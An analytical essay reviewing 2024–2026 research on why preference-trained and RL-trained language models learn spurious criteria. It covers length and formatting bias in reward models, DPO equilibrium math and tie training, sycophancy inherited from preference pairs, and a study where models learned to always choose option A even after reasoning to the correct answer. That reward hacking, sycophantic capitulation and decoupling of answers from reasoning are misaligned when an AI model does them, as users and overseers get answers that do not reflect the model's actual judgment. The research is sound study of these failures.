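*Structure* was preferred at every stage. When only one answer in a training pair was structured, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and the voters and the reward models each chose structure about 90% of the time. Movva and colleagues likewise found that headings, lists and bold text together raised an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 19 percentage points at equal length. The site's operators found a smaller effect, probably because Movva and colleagues combined the formatting features and left out math and coding questions. The reward models seem to have learned a preference that people do have. Votes don't show whether structure helps readers or merely appeals to them. To find that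 out, researchers would have to test what readers understood or remembered.

*Jargon* won 54.4% of the training pairs in which only one answer used it, but only 20.9% of the votes. This may be because technical words in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, whereas the rewriting added only the words. The labels could then be sound, and the error could lie in the reward models, which didn't detect that the expertise was missing. If so, this case is fairly close to the maze, where the cheese was in the corner until the researchers separated the two.

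*Length* gives the best evidence that the error lies in the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample as with the votes, and the voters mostly chose the shorter version. So the labels do not appear to have favored length, but the reward models did. *Vagueness* shows the same pattern, although in that case the human judgments came from researchers who knew what they were testing.

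On sycophancy, the reward models show little sign of a fault of their own, since they chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Three chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

Hedging was not among the five features, but Fein and colleagues tested it on questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. An ideal reward model would score a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it, since the hedge warns the reader, but all five reward models scored it lower. Hedging a correct answer also reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The labels that Movva and colleagues examined also disfavored uncertainty in at least one dataset, so the error may lie partly in the labels.

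### Most of the labels came from another reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues call the winning answers in the training data "human-chosen", but people chose few of them. The four reward models were trained on a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from several public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). The models used a later version of this collection, but the figures below are for its first release.

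| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

For the ArmoRM pairs, a language model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and the loser. In almost half of the human-labelled pairs, people labelled only whether the prompt was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal, and a fixed rule then decided which answer was better.

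Any bias in ArmoRM's scores would therefore have carried over into the labels. In formatting tests by Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM chose the bold version of an answer 98% of the time, so the 65.5% win rate for structured answers may partly reflect ArmoRM's preferences. In the new reward models' training data, such a bias is a fault in the labels, but it may have started when a reward model misgeneralized from earlier human labels.

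The GPT-4 pairs make the length result more surprising. Their creators designed the losing answers to look good but contain errors, in order to counter biases such as the preference for length. The four reward models learned from thousands of these pairs and still scored padded answers higher.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them further on 500 to 1,000 modified pairs per feature. They made these by taking training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and adding it to the losing answer. Disagreement with people fell by 22.7 percentage points on vagueness and 17.0 on jargon, so these biases depended on the training data. For length, the models chose the longer version 15.2 points less often, but disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Making the same shift at random would have reduced disagreement by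 about 5 points. The extra training apparently weakened the models' preference for length without making them better at identifying when a longer answer was justified.

### Exceptions learned one by one

A cleaner test would train the reward model on human labels and then check it on new pairs from the same source. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) did this with two large datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which chatbot users chose between answers to their own prompts.

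They trained a small reward model 25 times, leaving out a different part of the users each time, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent for 5. For each pair they calculated

memorization = P(correct | pair in training) − P(correct | pair left out),

where P(correct) is the average probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choice. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 otherwise. The difference is 0.5, so the model learned that pair individually and could not have worked it out from the others.

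The reward models tended to predict wins by longer or more complex answers without having seen the pair, but they tended to get wins by shorter or simpler answers right only if the pair had been in their training data. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs often had very brief winning answers, sometimes a single word. The reward models also usually had to memorize the PRISM cases in which people preferred an answer with a disclaimer.

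The reward models learned the rule "longer is better" and memorized many of the counterexamples as exceptions instead of correcting the rule. A policy in training writes new answers that aren't among the memorized exceptions, so the reward model scores them by the rule. This is the most direct evidence that reward models misgeneralize from human labels.

This evidence isn't conclusive. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causal effects, and five runs without each pair give only rough estimates. A more basic problem is that any good predictor would show some of this pattern. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time and the model can't judge quality, its best guess is always the longer answer, and it will be wrong about every exception it hasn't memorized. Establishing misgeneralization requires showing that the model gives length more weight than the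 labels justify. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on padded pairs suggest that this happens, but they come from different reward models and labelers.

### Applying the test to each link

Under the test from the maze experiments, a policy that pads its answers to get a higher score from a biased reward model is a case of reward misspecification, whatever caused the bias.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts this into a simple formula:

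r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the probability that people would really accept the answer, s is a spurious feature, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and people would accept a short answer 80% of the time and a padded one 60% of the time. If s is 0 for the short answer and 1 for the padded one, their rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. A policy trained to increase this reward can double it by switching from short answers to padded ones, even though acceptance falls from 80% to 60%. The formula doesn't show how s got into the reward.

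To find out, we have to apply the test to the reward model, with the labels as the standard, because its training rewarded agreement with them. When the reward model scores padding highly on new pairs, the labels are at fault if the same labelers would also choose the padding, and the reward model has misgeneralized if they would reject it. The voters in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues had not labeled the training data, so the result leaves both possibilities open. Verhoeven and colleagues used the right kind of labels but did not isolate length.

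The two verdicts are compatible. If a reward model has misgeneralized from sound labels, the policy trained on it faces a misspecified reward.

### How the CoinRun critic differs

The critic in CoinRun, which rated the end wall highly with or without a coin, resembles a biased reward model in that both are learned evaluators that came to rely on a feature that accompanied the goal in training. The comparison fails in several other respects.

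Neither the critic nor the mouse in the maze had counterexamples in training, whereas a reward model that favors length was trained on thousands and either failed to fit them or memorized them.

Further training with the coin in other places could also have corrected the critic's errors. The game would have given no reward at the wall, so the critic's estimates there would have fallen. In standard RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so it keeps giving padded responses high scores until someone retrains it on new labels.

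The change in conditions also has a different source, since in RLHF the policy causes it by writing new kinds of answers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* points out that a low training error guarantees an accurate reward model only where the training data is dense. Elsewhere the model may be badly wrong, and a policy can exploit its errors.

Finally, the policies trained on learned rewards mostly did what their reward models scored highly, unlike the CoinRun actor, which ran through the wall even though its critic rated the wall highest.

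## Can correct preference labels still teach a model to favor length?

A biased reward model can explain why a policy pads its answers, but DPO has no separate reward model. If a DPO-trained policy also writes overlong answers, the cause must be the preference pairs or how the policy learns from them.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data.

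The DPO formula predicts part of this growth, because a small β turns a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the policy. Park and colleagues tried β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers. But DPO's implied reward is fitted only to answers of the lengths that people compared, so no label shows whether an answer twice as long is any good. Park and colleagues link the growth to DPO's reliance on the implied reward outside its data, which they call out-of-distribution bootstrapping.

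They also changed the loss so that the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won, and answers then stayed close to their original length. They treat the original tilt toward length as a bias in people's preferences, although the longer answers may have been better.

### Why the first step favors length

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that preference training makes models rely on spurious features even when every label is correct, and that more data of the same kind won't remove that reliance. If they are right, length bias could be misgeneralization by the policy itself.

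The analysis uses a simplified policy in which each answer has a list of features φ. Some features measure quality and others are spurious, and training changes only the features' weights θ. The policy produces an answer with probability proportional to e^(θ·φ), where θ·φ is the weighted sum of the features.

For each preference pair, let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's. If θ now stands for the change in the weights since training began, the DPO loss for the pair is

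−log σ(β θ·Δφ).

With β = 1, this is also the loss for a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, so the result applies to ordinary RLHF too.

Each training step moves θ in the direction that lowers the average loss, which is the average over all pairs of

β (1 − σ(β θ·Δφ)) Δφ.

θ starts at zero and σ(0) is 1/2, so the first step is proportional to (β/2)μ, where μ is the average of Δφ. If winners are longer than losers on average, this step raises the weight on length, whatever the reason for the difference. In the data Park and colleagues used, the length entry of μ would be 3.9 tokens for the dialogues and 2.7 for the summaries.

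As the weights grow, pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for less. When z is small, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4, with an error below 0.02 for z between −1 and 1. The average step then becomes

(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ.

Here Σ is a table of averages. Its diagonal entries are the mean squared gaps between winner and loser on each feature, and the other entries measure how far the gaps on two features go together. Training settles where the step is zero:

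Σθ = (2/β)μ.

With one quality feature q and one length feature ℓ, the weight on length comes to

θ_ℓ = (2/β) (Σ_qq μ_ℓ − Σ_qℓ μ_q) / (Σ_qq Σ_ℓℓ − Σ_qℓ²).

The two terms in the second bracket are the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The first, *mean bias*, comes from winners being longer on average. The second, *correlation leakage*, comes from the correlation between length and quality. They describe it as weight meant for quality leaking into length, but the term has a minus sign, so it reduces the weight on length when longer answers tend to be better. This corrects for the extra length that merely came with extra quality.

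They prove that if either μ_ℓ or Σ_qℓ is nonzero, the final weight on length is "generically" nonzero. This means it is nonzero in every case outside a set of measure zero, just as two numbers drawn at random from a continuous range will almost surely differ.

### Correct labels are an exception

A small example shows how much depends on that word. Let β = 1, let the true weights be 0.2 for quality and 0 for length, and let

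Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

Quality gaps and length gaps then have a correlation of about 0.71, so longer answers are usually better, but length has no value of its own.

Suppose the labelers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and respond only to quality, with true weights of (0.2, 0) on quality and length. For small gaps, μ is then half of Σ times these weights, or (0.2, 0.1). The first training step therefore raises the length weight half as much as the quality weight. But at equilibrium the mean-bias term (2 × 0.1) and the leakage term (1 × 0.2) cancel, and the final weights equal the true ones.

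The next table follows the weights when each step has size 0.1.

| Steps | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.036 |
| 34 | 0.146 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.179 | 0.034 |
| 300 | 0.197 | 0.005 |

The policy first learns to favor length and then unlearns it.

The cancellation doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The set of exceptions has measure zero only if μ and Σ can vary independently. With correct Bradley–Terry labels they can't, because the true weights and Σ together determine μ. The cancellation doesn't depend on the small-gap approximation either. Training a log-linear policy with DPO is a form of logistic regression, and if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is lowest when the policy's implied win rates match the labelers'. That requires a weight of zero on length. The theorem's main exception is therefore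 the Bradley–Terry model of labeling, which DPO and RLHF both assume.

Now suppose the labels tilt slightly toward length, so that μ is (0.2, 0.15). The equilibrium becomes (0.1, 0.2), with twice as much weight on length as on quality. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the longer answer wins about 56% of the pairs instead of 54%. That change is too small to notice, and we can't tell from the 55.7% that Singhal and colleagues found in WebGPT which kind of labels it has. But labelers who gave length twice the weight of quality would produce exactly this μ. In that case the policy has learned what the labels reflect, and the error is in the labels.

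Moya and colleagues mention the cancellation in their proof but treat it as a coincidence, which they exclude with the word "generically". They also note, correctly, that their theory needs only the averages μ and Σ, not Bradley–Terry labelers. But they define a spurious feature as one that can change without affecting people's preferences when quality is held fixed, which restricts the values μ can take. Their example of where spurious features come from, annotators who prefer longer answers at the same quality, conflicts with this definition.

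One of their simulations tests the exception. The simulated labelers followed the Bradley–Terry formula and responded only to quality, which was correlated with the spurious features. Over 15,000 training steps on 10,000 pairs, the weight on the spurious features rose above the value given by the equilibrium formula, then drifted down but was still above it at the end. Moya and colleagues attribute this to the policy leaving the range where their approximation holds. The result would also fit the table above if the weight was still falling when training stopped.

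Two companion simulations fit the theory better, but neither involves correct labels. In one, the researchers chose μ freely and simulated no labelers. In the other, the labelers gave weight to the spurious features.

Another simulation seems to contradict the exception. According to the appendix, the labels again depended only on quality, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious features. When the researchers reversed that correlation, accuracy fell to just below chance, and training on up to 50,000 pairs didn't help. A policy with no weight on the spurious features would have been equally accurate under either correlation. Capping the total size of the weights, as the researchers did, encourages a policy to spread weight over correlated features, but with one quality feature and one spurious feature, even the tightest cap would leave accuracy above chance. Perhaps the labels or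 features differed from the appendix's description.

### When length keeps its weight

Correct labels can still leave weight on length in several realistic situations.

The simplest is stopping early. Fine-tuning often makes only one pass through the data, and in the table above, a policy that stopped after 34 steps would weight length more than a third as heavily as quality. That policy has wrongly learned to favor length from correct labels, although longer training on the same labels would fix the error.

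A model can also learn to favor length because labelers always pick the better answer and never make the occasional mistakes that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Suppose that in half the pairs, the winner leads by 1 on quality and by 1 on length, and in the other half, it leads by 2 on quality and the lengths are equal. With β = 1, the equilibrium formula gives quality and length a weight of 1 each, and the two weights tend toward equality however long training continues. Every label is right, but no pair shows a shorter answer beating a longer one. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the two channels would cancel even with perfect labelers, so the bias here depends on both the error-free labels and the unusual pattern of gaps.

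In this example, a few pairs in which the shorter response wins would eventually drive the weight on length toward zero, but very slowly. Preference datasets, including the three that Singhal and colleagues studied, contain many such pairs.

Near-perfect correlations have a similar effect. In an appendix on reward models, Moya and colleagues use a spurious feature that differs between two answers exactly when one of the quality features does, and by the same amount. The labels show that the two features together are worth 0.1, but not how much each contributes. Training from zero gives each 0.05, because every step updates them equally. The maze had the same ambiguity, since the cheese and the corner always occurred together. The main theorem excludes such cases because its equation then has more than one solution.

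If the correlation is 0.99 instead, the true weights are the only solution, but training takes much longer to reach them. For two features of equal spread, the slowest part of learning would take about 38 times as many steps as in the table.

A model may also detect a spurious feature more reliably than it detects quality. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network to pick the better of two items from mixed features that the network had to separate itself. When they reversed the spurious correlations, the network was right only about 25% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed between 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs. Their settings appear to make one of the spurious features a far more precise guide to the hidden quality than the quality features were. If so, relying on that feature was an effective way to predict correct labels.

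Length could play the same role in preference training, and it seems to have done so in the reward model trained on WebGPT. More preference pairs wouldn't solve this unless they helped the model judge correctness.

### Harm depends on a shift

Relying on a spurious feature does no harm as long as the feature is as predictive as it was in training. Moya and colleagues split a policy's shortfall in new conditions into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from the difference between training and deployment, and it remains even with unlimited data from the training conditions.

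The policy with weights (0.1, 0.2) illustrates the second part. In training, it scores the winner higher than the loser by an average of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05. If the better answers are instead shorter by the same average margin, the length entry of μ changes from 0.15 to −0.15. The average score difference then falls to −0.01, so the policy scores the worse answer higher on average.

A policy that adds words without adding quality breaks the correlation between length and quality, even if nothing else changes. Basic DPO doesn't detect this because it keeps training on the original preference pairs.

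### Choosing a hotel by its lobby

To test the theory on a language model, Moya and colleagues built a hotel-recommendation task. As in reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions with a correct answer key, none of the labels could be wrong. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which was better for the user. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Each description also included seven irrelevant details, such as the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby.

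In training, the irrelevant details had a 0.99 correlation with quality, so better hotels had bigger lobbies and newer buildings. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO for one pass over 5,000 pairs, then tested it with the correlation kept, removed or reversed. They also trained versions on data that was 30% *ties*, pairs of nearly equal quality with a randomly chosen winner. In *informative* ties, one hotel had the most impressive irrelevant details and the other had the least impressive. In the other ties, the details followed quality as usual, so they differed little between the two hotels.

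| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With 30% other ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The first row shows that the model relied on the irrelevant details. The 74% is slightly doubtful, because the paper also reports accuracies of 74.5% when the first hotel was better and 77.8% when the second was, and these can't average to 74.0%. But the fall to 64% doesn't depend on that figure, and a second set of runs gave almost the same result.

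With informative ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. A plausible explanation is that quality has more weight than the details. Reversed details would then narrow the gap between two hotels' scores without usually changing which one scores higher, while random details could outweigh a small difference in quality.

This is good evidence that a language model can learn the wrong criterion from correct labels. But the task combines perfect labels, one pass through the data and a nearly perfect correlation, which are the conditions under which this error is expected in theory. If the hotels' scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.99 would mean that the details favored the worse hotel in only about 4.5% of the pairs. Length predicts the preferred response much less reliably in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied.

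The model also only had to choose between two hotels. That tests which clues it uses to judge, and judging is closer to what a reward model does than to what a policy does. An experiment on length would have to measure how the trained model writes.

### Why training on ties works

A randomly labeled tie can still change the policy, even though the label contains no information about which answer is better. Suppose the policy scores the longer answer 1 point higher. The loss is 0.31 if the label favors the longer answer and 1.31 if it favors the shorter one, for an average of 0.81. If the policy scored the two equally, the loss would be 0.69 either way. The score gap raises the loss more when the label goes against it than it lowers the loss when the label agrees, so training pushes the two scores together. Because the answers are equal in quality, the policy can only do this by reducing the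 weight on whatever else differs between them.

In the equilibrium equation, ties increase the length entry of Σ but don't change μ, because their labels are random and favor neither side. The next table applies this to the example with slightly tilted labels, where the true weights were 0.2 and 0.

| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.100 | 0.200 |
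| 30% ties, with typical length gaps | 0.146 | 0.108 |
| 30% ties, with mean squared length gaps five times as large | 0.181 | 0.038 |

The ties reduce the weight on length and restore most of the weight on quality. If the labels had been correct, the same ties would have left the final weights at (0.2, 0). When there are many features, Moya and colleagues have to assume that the ties don't indirectly strengthen the pull toward spurious features.

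The example also shows that we can't use tie training to diagnose the cause of a bias. The labels here were tilted, but genuine ties corrected most of the damage. If tie training made a chat model's answers shorter, we still wouldn't know whether the original labels were sound or biased.

The first few ties have the most effect. In a separate set of hotel runs, when the correlation was reversed, accuracy rose from 64.1% to about 75.5% with 10% ties in the data, and to 86.4% with 50% ties.

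In a follow-up study, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie has no effect if the policy already scores both answers equally. They therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs first, then chose the ties where its scores for the two answers differed most. In a new version of the hotel task, a model trained with 500 ties chosen this way reached 92.1% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random.

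They also tested emojis, which are closer to the formatting habits of chat models. The safer of two answers always won, and it usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. The selected ties, which the researchers made by deleting the emojis from the winning answer, gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for random ties.

### Judges who see only what looks good

Critics of tie training object that it requires the judgment that is missing from the labels. Suppose labelers work quickly and choose whichever answer looks good at a glance, and that looking good at a glance has a correlation of 0.8 with being good. The policy will then learn to produce answers that look good at a glance, since nothing predicts the labels better. To correct this with ties, developers need pairs of answers that are equally good even though one looks better at a glance. But they can only find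 pairs that look equally good on closer inspection, and careful judges may share many of the quick labelers' mistakes.

One of the researchers behind tie training largely accepted this. The method can reduce a model's reliance on first impressions that closer inspection would correct, but it can't take the model beyond the best judgment available. It addresses goal misgeneralization rather than misspecified rewards, and it doesn't help anyone find pairs of equal quality.

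If even careful judges are mildly impressed by padding, they will call a good short answer and a slightly worse padded one a tie. Training on that pair teaches the policy to favor neither answer, when it should favor the short one. This would still be better than a policy that strongly favored the padded answer.

Even with unlimited data, ordinary preference training can give weight to looking good when labelers never err, as in the example with two kinds of pairs, but not when they follow the Bradley–Terry formula and respond only to quality. The reply also claimed that training gives weight to looking good even with unlimited data and labels that perfectly match real quality, which isn't true in general.

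### A habit that no pair contains

The features in these experiments were all visible in the training pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a habit that a model acquired even though the pairs contained no examples of it. They asked models factual multiple-choice questions and objected to correct answers with a message such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. They then measured how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

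OLMo-3-7B, an open model, gave in to objections 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward. Its developers had created about half of the preference pairs without asking anyone to compare the answers. In those pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. This shortcut is reasonable because the large model's answers are usually better, but the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection.

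When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate rose to 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the models' rates.

The DPO formula suggests why. If one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels is

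log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected writers would produce the answer y. Raising this reward moves the policy toward everything that distinguishes the first writer from the second, including habits that matter only in other situations.

Blank and colleagues looked for a more ordinary explanation and found none. Only 4% of the pairs involved more than one turn of conversation. In 11 of those, the user corrected a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. When just one answer in a pair endorsed the user's false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so the pairs mostly discouraged agreeing with mistakes. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the habit, while about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced it in full.

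This case resembles the maze more closely than any of the evidence on length does. The preferred answers were generally better, the model kept its knowledge, and the bad behavior appeared in a situation that training had hardly covered. It is less clear that the model pursued a goal. It seems to have picked up one writer's general character, including a tendency to give in.

The effect also depends on how developers make the pairs. Tülu 3, another open model, learned from pairs in which GPT models judged answers from many writers, and it gave in slightly less often after DPO. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy with three other tests and found that most of it came from earlier training, while preference training often added little. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three human datasets were only somewhat more validating than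 rejected ones, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Blank and colleagues did not measure length, but a preference for length could spread in the same way. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, the pairs will have a length gap that no labeler chose, and the first training step will raise the weight on length along with the weight on quality. Researchers could use the same method to test this directly, by training a separate policy on each of several pairs of writers and checking whether the policies' answers get longer as the ratio of the writers' average answer lengths increases.

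## What do language models learn when a shortcut earns the same correct reward?

The hotel task showed that a language model can learn the wrong criterion from correct preference labels. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models with reinforcement learning on a reward that was always correct, which is closer to the maze experiment. The shortcut was to choose option A on a math question rather than go to the corner of a maze.

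### The answer is always A

The researchers turned grade-school word problems into four-option multiple-choice questions, 1,266 for training and 135 for testing. A language model wrote the three wrong options, which were meant to look like the results of common mistakes. In the biased training set, the correct answer was always option A. The unbiased training set had the same questions and options, but the correct answer was in a random position, as in the test.

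Ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families were trained with GRPO, using three random seeds. Training rewarded them for choosing the correct option and for using the required format, but not for the quality of their written reasoning.

Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% accuracy to 31% and chose A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after unbiased training but 26% after biased training, when it chose A on 99% of the questions. These scores are almost useless for judging the models' math. If a quarter of the correct answers are A, a model that chooses another letter only 6% of the time can score at most 25% + 6% = 31%, however well it calculates.

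Every reward in training was correct, and these models score low on the same reward in the test. This meets the criterion for goal misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues proposed. Training used no reward model or human labeler, so the error must lie in what the policy learned.

### Right reasoning, wrong letter

In one test question, juice box B costs $5 more than box A, box C costs $7 more than box A, and the model has to find how much more box C costs than box B. After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the difference was $2, which was option D, but then chose option A, which was $3.

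Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling* and measured it in two ways. A simple program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was the correct answer, and a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table shows the share of all test questions on which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. "Recovered" models had further training on unbiased questions.

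| Model | Unbiased, judge | Biased, judge | Biased, number check | Recovered, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 9.9% | 28.6% |

A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75% of the questions. If Qwen2.5-3B came close to that, nearly nine in ten of its errors followed reasoning that the judge marked correct. The number check found far fewer cases, partly because it misses a correct answer if the reasoning later mentions another number. The paper's margins of error for this model are also unreliable, since they include a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around an average rate of zero, which is impossible because rates can't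 be negative.

Decoupling can have causes other than biased training. In the small Gemma model, the judge found decoupling on 31% of the questions after unbiased training, and biased training did not increase that rate.

Llama 3.1-8B seems to have lost some skill as well. It chose the right letter on 31% of the questions and reached the right answer in its reasoning on another 29%, so its reasoning was right on at most about 60%. Without the biased training, it answered 82% correctly. Reasoning can deteriorate much further. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model with reinforcement learning on stories that test whether it can track what the characters believe, using a dataset in which a shortcut gave away the answers. A language model rated the logical consistency of the trained model's reasoning at 1.0 out of 10, down from 4.5 before training.

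The models that could still do arithmetic resemble the mouse, which could still solve mazes. But the mouse needed that skill to reach the corner, whereas choosing A takes no skill. Shah and colleagues require that a misgeneralized goal be a non-trivial task, and it is doubtful that "choose A" qualifies. The experiment therefore resembles the maze more in its reward than in the behavior the models learned.

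### Other subjects and further training

After biased training, the models also favored answer A on subjects absent from the training data. Mishra and colleagues gave them 50 questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of them after biased training, compared with 27% after unbiased training. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B went from 34% to 82%. With 50 questions, each run's rate is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points, much less than these increases.

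They also asked the models to choose between two careers, killing people for money (option A) and honest work (option B). Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 answers after biased training, up from 4% before. When the researchers swapped the options, the rate fell to zero, so the model had learned to favor a position, not violence. The test used a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

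The researchers trained the biased models for another 200 steps on questions with shuffled answers to see whether they would unlearn the habit. Some models returned to normal on the math test, but others still chose A too often. The habit was more persistent in other subjects. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the 50 questions, no less than before the extra training. The same model still chose the harmful career 70% of the time. A developer who checked only the math results could conclude too early that a model had recovered.

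### Why did some models resist?

The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy and rarely took the shortcut. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B has more parameters than Qwen2.5-7B and relied on the shortcut almost completely.

A difference in reward may be part of the explanation. If a model solves a share s of the questions correctly, trying to solve them earns an average reward of s, while choosing A earns 1. Training therefore favors the shortcut by 1 − s, even though every individual reward is correct. Mishra and colleagues write that the two strategies earn identical rewards, but this is true only of a model that never makes mistakes.

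Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a simplified version of this competition. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let reinforcement learning change only how often it uses each one. They prove that the model eventually stops using policies that earn less than the highest reward. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the share of whichever one the model used more at the start grows relative to the others.

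With just two policies, their equations imply that the logarithm of the odds of using the shortcut grows at the rate

2w(1 − w)(1 − s),

where w is the share of answers in which the model currently uses the shortcut. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems when it can write out its reasoning, but only 40% when it must answer immediately. The reward gap is 0.05 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so at the same w the shortcut gains ground 12 times as fast when the model can't reason.

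Mishra and colleagues trained their models in three stages. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, gave an answer followed by reasoning in the second, and reasoned before answering in the third. The first stage may therefore have taught the shortcut before the models could earn rewards by reasoning. Once a model always chose A, every answer in a GRPO group would earn the same reward for correctness. No answer would have an advantage over the others, so nothing in the later stages would push the model back toward solving the problems.

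The same reasoning suggests why some models changed little. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly also gets almost no signal from GRPO, so training has little effect on it. But the study has no runs that began with the reasoning format, which would be the obvious test of whether the first stage was responsible. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages affects behavior in new environments.

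Barzdukas and colleagues also show that correct rewards can favor one existing behavior over another without teaching a new skill. They first trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused questions labeled B, while Bob did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. The researchers had deliberately trained both characters into the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training favors one existing behavior over another in this way.

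Another experiment seems to contradict the idea that competence protects a model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions with web search and math questions with Python. All the factual training questions included a cue, such as an instruction to put the answer in special tags. When they added that cue to test math questions, the model searched the web on 23.4% of them, compared with 1.7% without the cue. Other cues, attached to the math training questions, did not make the model use Python on factual questions. During training, the model had improved greatly at the factual questions but hardly at all at the math.

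Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only once a model can use the tool reliably. The two studies are compatible if shortcut formation depends on how much training changes the model's behavior. Training strongly reinforced searching on the factual questions, and the model came to associate the cue with searching. A model that solves its training questions from the start has little new behavior to associate with a cue.

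### How reliable must a shortcut be?

Option A was correct in every training question, whereas the longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the pairs in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied. Perfect shortcuts can also occur by accident. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of difficult science questions, always stores the correct answer first. Training a model on those questions without shuffling the options would give it the same shortcut.

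Yang and colleagues tested weaker correlations, which Mishra and colleagues did not. When the cue had always accompanied questions that called for a search during training, adding it to math questions raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was about 12 points when this held 90% or 80% of the time, and at most about 2 points at 70% or below. These figures come from one run per condition, with only 30 training steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

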